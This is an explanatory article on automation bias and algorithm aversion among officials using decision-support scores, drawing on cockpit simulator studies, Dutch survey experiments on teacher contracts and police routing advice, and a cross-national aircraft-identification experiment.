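# Automation bias and the delegation of civic and political decisions to algorithms

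## Automation bias and the belief that algorithms are neutral

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the system's errors. Psychologists first studied it in aviation and medicine. It now also concerns government, because public agencies use algorithms to help decide who waits for trial in jail, whose benefit claim to investigate and which families a social worker should visit. Many of these systems use records about many people to produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something.

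In most high-stakes public work an official still makes the decision, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). In this arrangement, called decision support, an algorithm advises and a person formally decides. Under full automation, the output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Automation bias requires someone who could have decided otherwise, so a fully automated system can do a great deal of harm without anyone showing it. In an intermediate case, a person signs every decision but the agency has left them no time, information or authority to disagree. Explaining their agreement by their psychology would then overlook the constraints that caused it.

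A caseworker in a benefits office is a typical street-level official (a public employee who decides individual cases). In a hypothetical case, the caseworker's screen shows a fraud score of 9 out of 10 because the system has found a payment that the claimant did not declare. The file contains a letter in which a former employer explains that the payment was back pay for work done before the claim began. The letter is enough to show that the score is wrong.

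### How the errors happen

If the caseworker stops the benefit anyway, they make a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated output although other available evidence contradicts it. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. For example, the score is 1 out of 10 and the payslips in the file are crude forgeries, but the caseworker never looks at them because no flag came up.

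In *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flying and related tasks, Skitka counted as commission errors both following a directive without checking it and following it despite seeing contrary evidence. In the benefits office, the two would look the same to an observer. But a caseworker who never opened the letter needs time or a prompt to open it, while one who read the letter and believed the score needs a reason to think scores can be wrong.

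As for why people do this, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc draw two explanations from the older psychology: people take the machine to be better than they are, and people avoid mental effort. Newer evidence fits both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. Competing work matters too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that operators grow complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. An agency cannot do much about its staff's attitudes, but it does decide how many files land on a desk each day and how many forms an override requires.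 (An override is an official's decision to depart from the algorithm's output.)

### When following the score is reasonable

Relying on a good system is sensible, not a bias, even if it sometimes leads to mistakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, found that the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was right and raised them by 86.6% when it was wrong. If those two effects stayed fixed, the software would reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about four cases in ten, though prescribers relying on it would still sometimes choose the wrong drug. Skitka's volunteers likewise did better overall with an automated aid than without one, but worse on the events that the aid missed.

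A person therefore shows automation bias only if they relied on the system when it was wrong and could have known it was wrong. If the file had held no letter to show the error, the caseworker who stopped the benefit would still have made a mistake, perhaps a terrible one for the claimant, but would not have shown automation bias.

Researchers have tried to pin this down. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, adopts a definition on which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that definitions of this sort run two faults together: trusting the machine too much or too little in general, and trusting it in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level as

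γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H),

where y^H is the person's own judgment, y^AI is the machine's recommendation and a is the final decision. In words, γ is how often the person goes with the machine when the two disagree. (When they agree, nobody can tell who is relying on whom.) Over-reliance then means a γ higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. A caseworker and the fraud system disagree on 100 files, and the system is right on 70 of them. In 20 of the other 30, a document such as the employer's letter exposes the error. In the last 10, nothing does. A rational caseworker overrides the system in exactly those 20 files and gets 90 right. A colleague who always follows the system over-relies on it and gets 70 right. A third caseworker also overrides 20 times but picks the files at random. This caseworker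 has the ideal reliance level, 80%, but gets only 62 right on average, fewer than the colleague who always follows the system. An agency that only tells its staff to override more often may get more of this indiscriminate overriding.

### Distrust, and trust that depends on the claimant

People also err by trusting algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgment, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. After the back-pay case, our caseworker might ignore the next ten high scores, even if nine of them are correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected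 that output.

Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice when it fits one's stereotypes or prior beliefs and discounting it when it does not. For example, a caseworker might stop the benefit of a claimant with a foreign surname because of a risk score of 9 out of 10, but check the file and override the same score for a claimant who resembles the caseworker's own neighbours. This is hard to spot because each decision looks like ordinary professional discretion, and the pattern only appears across many files. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc set out to test the hypothesis that an algorithm might make this worse than a human adviser would, because officials may feel justified in acting on an existing prejudice when a seemingly objective number supports it. Whether or not that hypothesis holds, selective adherence weakens the usual reassurance that a human will catch a biased algorithm's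 errors.

### Two measures of automation bias

Studies of automation bias do not all measure the same thing, so their results can seem to conflict even when they are compatible.

One approach is to count how often people follow wrong advice. Participants first give their own judgment, then see the advice, then decide. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, borrows from an earlier review the idea of counting the cases in which people abandon a correct first judgment for a wrong output. Kahn and colleagues used the same sequence in their experiment. Participants identified a military target, received advice and could then change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the possible outcomes when person and machine disagree. People over-rely on the machine when they switch from a right answer to its wrong one, and wrongly rely on themselves when they keep a wrong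 answer despite the machine's right one.

The other approach is to test whether people follow an algorithm more than they would follow an equally wrong human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed all their participants the same kind of numerical score. They told some that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and the rest that consultants had. They criticized earlier work on risk scores for covering only criminal justice. They also objected that it compared people who got algorithmic advice with people who got no advice, so an effect might have come from any expert-looking number. Their third criticism was that participants saw no evidence against the advice, so they never had to choose between the score and something else. In their own study, a written evaluation always contradicted the score.

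How often people follow wrong advice from software and whether they follow it more readily than wrong advice from a person are separate measures, and neither replaces the other. A caseworker who would stop a benefit just as readily on a colleague's mistaken word shows no automation bias by the second measure, but the claimant still loses the money. For the claimant, the first measure is the one that matters. The second matters to an agency deciding whom or what to consult, because a high rate of following wrong advice does not by itself show that replacing the software with a consultant would help. The agency should also consider that a colleague's error misleads one office, while a software error can mislead every office in the same way on the same day.

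### Why officials want numbers

People who expect an algorithm to be neutral reason roughly that software has no relatives, grudges or moods, so its output favours nobody. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this the "promise of neutrality" and count it among the reasons agencies buy such systems. Promoters of predictive policing in the United States, for instance, presented it as a race-neutral answer to discriminatory policing.

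The appeal of impersonal calculation is much older than machine learning. The historian Theodore Porter described it in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and restated the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Porter thinks that when experts rely on strict calculation by rule, it is more often a sign of weakness than of power or a wish to look like physicists. Trusted professions get to use their judgment, but those that face suspicious outsiders give it up for rules, which protect them from accusations of favouritism. These experts keep what Porter calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, leading American accountants argued that figures alone mislead and that the public should rely on professional interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories, and the accountants largely lost.

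Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The Corps had long worked comfortably within a patronage system with congressmen who wanted projects for their districts. A 1936 law then required it to show that the benefits of any flood-control project exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, began attacking the Corps's figures in hearings, and the Corps had to explain its methods in increasing detail. The worst trouble came from within the government, when the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. *In Numbers We Trust*,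 Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that each analysis matched its agency's mandate and that small and large farmers manipulated the analyses for their own ends.

Porter's argument gives the caseworker a motive that the psychologists' explanations leave out, which is avoiding blame. A caseworker who follows the score can cite it to a supervisor or a court, while one who believes a letter is personally responsible for the decision and has nobody to share the blame if the letter turns out to be forged. Caseworkers can defer to the score for this reason knowingly, so training them to notice their cognitive biases would do little about it.

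### Four places where choices enter

The agencies on the Kings River disagreed because they chose to measure different things. Any scoring system involves such choices, and the fraud score involves at least four.

Someone must choose what the system predicts, because no database records fraud directly. The developers might use past cases in which an investigator found an overpayment, but these include people who misread a form. They might instead use convictions, but these leave out most of what the agency cares about. The choice changes which people the system ranks highest.

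The choice of records can also introduce bias. If investigators spent the last decade on a few neighbourhoods, the known cases will come from those neighbourhoods, and the software will treat living there as a warning sign. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, it is well documented that algorithms pick up systematic bias from historical data and perpetuate it.

The agency also has to decide how high a score triggers an investigation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 of 10,000 claimants are cheating. With the same software and data, a low threshold catches 160 of the cheats but also flags 490 honest people, who are called false positives. A high threshold reduces the false positives to 98 but catches only 100 cheats.

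Which threshold is better depends on which error counts as worse. Write M for the harm of missing a fraud, W for the harm of wrongly flagging an honest person, and p for the probability that this claimant is cheating. Flagging does less expected harm than not flagging when pM > (1 − p)W, that is, when

p > W / (W + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should flag anyone whose probability of fraud is above 50%. The cut-off falls to 20% if a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, and rises to 80% if a wrongful flag is four times as bad. At the 20% cut-off, four in five people are honest. Data can help estimate the probability of fraud, but it can't determine how bad each error is, because that depends on how much the agency minds each kind of harm. An agency that sets its threshold by the number of investigators it employs has still chosen a ratio between the two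 harms, but without discussing it.

### Consistency is not neutrality

What an algorithm can offer is consistency: the same input produces the same output. This is worth having. Two claimants with identical records get identical scores, whichever office they visit and however tired the staff are. In Triple Canopy's *the greatest number*, an interview, Porter glosses the hope that a measurement is objective in just this way: any two experts would have arrived at the same result. But the Corps and the Bureau could each have passed that test internally and still contradicted each other about the dam. A rule that adds two points to the fraud score of everyone who rents a home is perfectly consistent. Neutrality between people, or between values, is a different property, and repeating a calculation cannot supply it. (Whether a score can be fair to different groups in every sense at once is a further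 dispute, which American courts made famous.)

An algorithm's consistency holds only for one fixed version of the program, and a retrained version may score the same person differently. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) is a field experiment in college admissions, motivated by the concern that scores contain arbitrary variation. It tests whether that variation affects expert reviewers' decisions.

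Confusing the two properties can weaken the human check. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers. According to the public register that lists the tool, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. One hazard identified in the study is that a caseworker might approve a wrong recommendation because Avola seems only to implement the law, and so seems free of the data problems that affect other algorithms. Human oversight is a legal or organisational requirement that a person be able to understand, question and reverse an automated output. It does little for a claimant when that person sees nothing to question.

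Unaided officials are not a safe alternative. They have prejudices too, they disagree with one another, and nobody can rerun their judgement on past cases to see what would change. Porter, though sceptical of numbers, warns in the interview against idealising a welfare system in which a few people hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may attend to the suffering of people near them, but such a system is especially bad for those whom others see as different.

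*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides direct evidence that a score can also help. In a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases, child-protection workers decided what to investigate with or without an algorithm's support. With the algorithm, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children decreased. The workers shifted investigations toward children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions. Grimon and Mills also estimated the effects of letting the algorithm decide alone, and concluded that workers and algorithm together would be more efficient and more equitable.

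## The flight-simulator experiments and later laboratory tests

Airlines automated their cockpits largely to reduce human error. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began to test whether automation produced errors of its own. They published their best-known experiment with Mark Burdick in 1999.

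### Students at a simulated cockpit

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a computer screen. They focused mostly on using a joystick to keep a symbol over a drifting target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

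The aid failed at twelve events. At six, it gave no prompt. According to Skitka, students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. At the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed 65% of these instructions on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and one followed none.

The aid still helped slightly overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. The whole gain came from the 88 events at which the aid worked, where aided students averaged 83.0 correct responses and unaided students 71.9. By subtraction, aided students responded correctly to about 5.6 of the other twelve events, and unaided students to 11.8. Each failure of the aid therefore lost about four times as many correct responses as each success gained.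 At that rate, an aid that failed more than about one time in five would have done net harm, unless the students had noticed how bad it was and stopped trusting it.

The comparison with unaided students shows that the aid made people miss events they would otherwise have caught. The experiment had no similar comparison for the 65% figure. Nobody received the same wrong instructions from a human co-pilot, so the students might have followed a person just as often.

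### Pilots and other professionals

Students have little training and nothing at stake, so the researchers also tested professional pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help them recognise an engine fire. During the flight the alerting system displayed a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

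So the pilots knew the rule but did not apply it, and some may not have realised this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described how they had decided were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An agency that asks its caseworkers whether they read the file before acting on a score could get sincere but wrong answers.

A fire warning calls for quick action whatever device it comes from, so the false alarm alone does not prove that automation was to blame. Aviation Today also mentions a study by other researchers that did compare equipment. In that study, 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

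Experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments concerned healthcare and only three public administration. In one of the healthcare experiments, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with a system that suggested a diagnostic category. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), also in the review, found that people with a moderate general knowledge of AI over-relied on it the most, while those with very little tended to avoid it and those with a lot relied on it most sensibly. A short introductory course on AI might therefore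 make some officials more likely to over-rely on it.

### Why people fail to check

"People like to take short cuts," Skitka told Aviation Today. The researchers suspected that people relied on automation to save effort and because they trusted it, but also for social reasons. People work less hard in groups, and they may treat the computer as another member of the team. They may also feel less responsible for a task they share with it, or defer to it as they would to someone in authority.

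Students who said that the aid made them more accurate made more errors, and so did those who said they felt it had taken over responsibility for the task (the correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.66). But as a group the students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. It is also unclear whether these beliefs led to the errors or the reverse, since a student who never looked at the gauges would have found little reason to doubt the aid.

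Skitka then tested whether people who follow a wrong instruction overlook the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. Two hundred students took part in three studies based on written scenarios. In one scenario, an aircraft's computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), they averaged 0.01, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the people in the simulator had failed to look at the contrary evidence.

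That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A written scenario shows readers the contrary evidence and states its reliability as a percentage, and few real jobs provide either. A busy operator might also glance at a gauge without taking in what it shows. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people never consult readily accessible contrary evidence, like the caseworker who leaves the employer's letter unopened, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The weak form plausibly amounts to negligence.

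Students in the scenarios also tended to prefer action. In one scenario, set in a nuclear power plant, either the computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed while the other showed nothing wrong, and students leaned toward whichever source indicated a shutdown. In the flight simulator, the wrong instructions called for an action, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or something else. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect a wish to act more than trust in computers.

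The remaining possible explanation is divided attention. In this literature, complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked it to manual tasks that compete for attention. According to Romeo and Conti, Parasuraman and Manzey see complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same mechanisms of attention and decision-making, while other researchers stress differences in their causes. The students in the simulator did have a competing task, which was steering with a joystick. But those with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the work no easier, so if the aid freed any of their attention, they do not seem to have used it for steering.

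### What reduced the errors

Skitka tried several remedies on another 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference. That person shared the duty to watch the instruments but also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help, and neither did training that told students they must verify. Teaching students about automation bias did help. Those who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the normal training. In this experiment, they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

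Mosier and colleagues varied how far professional pilots were held accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), whose study is included in Romeo and Conti, found something similar with AI advice on hiring. Stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect, while telling them that the AI could be wrong made them check its recommendations more thoroughly.

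Making people decide before they see the advice looks more promising. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), people who saw the AI's suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think by using this design, delaying the advice, or showing it only on request. When the AI was wrong, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants preferred the explanations, which took less effort.

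Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who made their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it when the AI disagreed, and tended to trust the AI too much later when it agreed. Showing the AI's advice first improved diagnostic accuracy, but the AI's errors then influenced doctors more. The better order therefore depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. In a benefits office, deciding first also means reading every file before looking at the score, and agencies often buy scores so that staff can skip most of the files.

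Software designers tend to offer explanations as the remedy, but these have a poor record in the review. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas of a mammogram. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions.

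### When people reject an algorithm

Other experiments suggest that people can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how successful real business students had been, using data from their applications. A statistical model also made predictions from the same data. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts, saw the model's forecasts, or both, and learned the right answer after each one. Others did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

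The model predicted the students' actual results better than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. But people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to bet on it, and their confidence in it fell. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in three further experiments that varied what people saw. In two of them, people ranked American states by airline passengers, and the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the last, people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation. Across all five studies, 83% of those who watched both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people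 who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, got a different result by asking a different question. They had 202 people guess a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some participants learned that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had computed it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true. The measure was the weight on advice:

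weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds and moves to 152 after seeing advice of 163 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as human. The effect also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers whom the team asked to predict the outcome expected the opposite. "Appreciation" is relative, though. Advice that pools hundreds of guesses deserves more weight than one's own single guess, yet even people who thought it came from an algorithm moved less than halfway toward it on average.

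The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the *Algorithm Aversion* experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Aversion set in after people had watched the model err. The preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues made participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which people tend to overvalue. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

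The flight-simulator students also saw the aid make errors, or could have seen them, yet many kept following it. The most likely reason is a difference in feedback. Dietvorst's participants got the correct answer after every practice forecast, so they could not avoid noticing the model's mistakes. The students had to check the map or gauges to find out that the aid was wrong, and those who had stopped checking would still think it was correct.

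People's stated preferences are a weak guide to how much they rely on algorithms. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 study, found people about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many shifted toward the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not shift. Gaube and colleagues (2021), another study in Romeo and Conti, found that radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it came from an AI, yet still relied on it. An agency therefore cannot assume that staff who complain about its software are checking the software's output.

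### From the cockpit to the benefits office

The figures from the cockpit experiments do not transfer to a benefits office. A pilot who looks at the right instruments can usually find out quickly whether an engine is on fire, and Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* extends an argument from aviation only to other high-technology settings that operate within the constraints of the physical world. The students knew that their gauges were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted them was plainly a mistake. A caseworker who doubts an employer's letter is not necessarily being careless, because the letter might be a forgery. The simulator aid was also right most of the time, whereas a fraud system with a low threshold can flag more honest people than cheats. None of the cockpit experiments tested how people treat an aid that unreliable.

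The failure to look probably carries over, since it requires only that checking takes effort and the machine seems good enough. The preference for action may make things worse for claimants, because a high fraud score is a reason to act, while the letter is a reason to leave the claimant alone.

Feedback may be the most important difference between the cockpit and the benefits office. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine is likely to find out, but a caseworker who wrongly stops a benefit finds out only if the claimant complains and someone passes the result back. Some claimants will not complain. Staff in such an office would rarely learn of the score's mistakes and could go on trusting it for years.

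## Survey experiments on Dutch civil servants, police officers and American cadets

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in all, to test whether automation bias also appears in public administration. None of the cockpit experiments had involved an official deciding about a person.

### A teacher's contract

Participants acted as board members of an imaginary Dutch secondary school. Real boards include parents and other volunteers, so the first two experiments could use ordinary citizens. The school had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants learned that an algorithm had produced the score, and the others that consultants had. Both groups read that the score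 was 95% accurate.

The teachers' scores were 8, 6 and 4. The teacher with the 4 always had a good or mixed written evaluation, and one of the others had the bad one. Anyone who dropped the teacher with the 4 had therefore followed the score over the written evaluation. The scenario draws on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good record who lost her job because of an algorithmic score.

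| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of following the algorithm by the odds of following the consultants, so a value above 1 would suggest automation bias. The source of the advice made no detectable difference among citizens. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants.

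### What the null result rules out

Roughly nine in ten participants overrode the score, whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants. Equal over-reliance on both would also have counted as no automation bias in this experiment.

But the design made overriding easy. The score and the evaluation appeared side by side in one table, so nobody could make the mistake of failing to look, which Skitka attributed to the flight-simulator students. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a caseworker never opens the employer's letter. Participants also made only one decision, with a system they had never used. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that pilots and doctors defer more because they work with reliable automation every day, and they warn that officials may come to defer more too.

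It is also debatable whether the score was wrong, since the teachers were imaginary and there was no correct choice. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate but not how often the personnel officer was right, so anyone who believed that figure had a decent reason to follow the score. About eight in ten citizens instead dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. They may have been sensibly independent, or they may have underrated a number that came without reasons.

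The experiments could also have missed small effects. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the two citizen samples, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% the consultants, with an odds ratio of 1.07 and an interval from 0.77 to 1.48. If the true rate for consultants was 10.5%, the rate for the algorithm could be between about 8% and 15%. A large preference for algorithms looks unlikely in this setting, but a difference of four percentage points would matter to an agency with 100,000 files.

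Other research suggests that the choice of participants also affects the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that found it recruited people from an online marketplace for paid tasks, who had little stake in the answer and good reason to hurry. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the three of these nine that matched experts with familiar tasks.

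### A Moroccan surname

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the surname El Amrani for others. El Amrani is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes in the Netherlands. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dropped the low-scoring teacher when she had the Dutch name and 12.3% when she had the Moroccan one (odds ratio 1.50).

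This result is the experiment's evidence for selective adherence, and it is not strong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction in advance, and it gave p = 0.04. The more usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The teacher with the Moroccan name also always had the lowest score, so participants may have been more willing to drop a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. To separate prejudice against the teacher from selective use of the advice, researchers would need to give her a high score as well and see whether participants discounted it.

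The algorithm also did not increase discrimination, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had feared it might. The Moroccan name raised the share of participants who dropped the teacher from 6.2% to 12.9% when the score came from consultants, and from 10.6% to 11.6% when it came from the algorithm. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what we would expect if a seemingly objective number made people feel freer to discriminate.

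Among civil servants the effect of the name reversed. They dropped the low-scoring teacher in 8.3% of cases when she had a Dutch name and in 5.0% when she had the Moroccan one. The survey went out weeks after the Dutch government fell over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm. A third of the respondents mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also consider the possibility that civil servants wanted to look unprejudiced when answering through a panel with links to the government.

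The scandal may also explain why the civil servants were wary of the algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

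The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* already lists selective adherence among the risks of AI for civil servants. The worry is reasonable, but in these experiments only one borderline result among citizens supports it, and the result among officials was the opposite.

### Dutch police and predicted escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied a different kind of prior belief, the professional hunch. In an online survey, Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to choose which of two places to go to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

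The researchers had asked officers beforehand which place they would expect to be right. For the cash-machine robbery, officers chose the one near the motorway, because such robbers almost always escape in fast cars. The experiment then randomly varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' usual judgment and whether it came with a short explanation. About 400 officers received the survey. The final sample was 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios between them.

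Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, trust averaged 5.26 for advice that matched professional judgment and 4.73 for advice that clashed with it. With an explanation, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Selten and colleagues estimated that a match raised trust by 0.38 points overall (p = 0.003). The estimated increase from an explanation, 0.13 points, was not statistically significant.

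They conclude that officers trust and follow AI advice that confirms their own judgement. The data support a milder claim, since officers' trust was above the midpoint of the scale even for advice that contradicted them, so they hardly rejected it. Trust was also only weakly linked to behaviour. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation (p = 0.045), so a gap of 0.38 points would correspond to odds only about 10% higher.

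The finding that explanations had no effect is uncertain. The 95% interval runs up to a gain of 0.40 points, slightly more than the estimated effect of matching advice, and with so few officers the experiment could easily have missed an effect that size. Chance may also have widened the gap between matching and clashing advice. Among officers who saw no explanation, those who got matching advice reported more trust in technology generally than those who got clashing advice. Selten and colleagues thought this imbalance was too small to matter and might have resulted from the advice itself.

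They call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, but some of it may be good reasoning. Suppose an officer thinks there is an 80% chance that the robbers took the motorway, and the system picks the right one of two routes 70% of the time. If the system recommends the motorway, the officer should be about 90% sure that it is right. If it recommends the other route, the officer should be only about 37% sure. Trusting the second recommendation less is a mistake only if the officer's 80% estimate was unfounded, which can't be checked because the scenarios were fictional and the robbers had no actual route.

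The stakes were also hypothetical. Officers said they could relate to the scenarios, but no one could actually escape if they chose badly. Selten and colleagues point out that officers in the field often work in small teams or under pressure to decide quickly, and may then treat advice differently.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

Sensible independence is easier to tell from stubbornness when the experimental task has a right answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

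Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds in which they saw each aircraft for either seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their minds. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

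People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often after AI advice than human advice when the adviser was still in training, but less often when the adviser had been extensively tested. Confidence also mattered, as people who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

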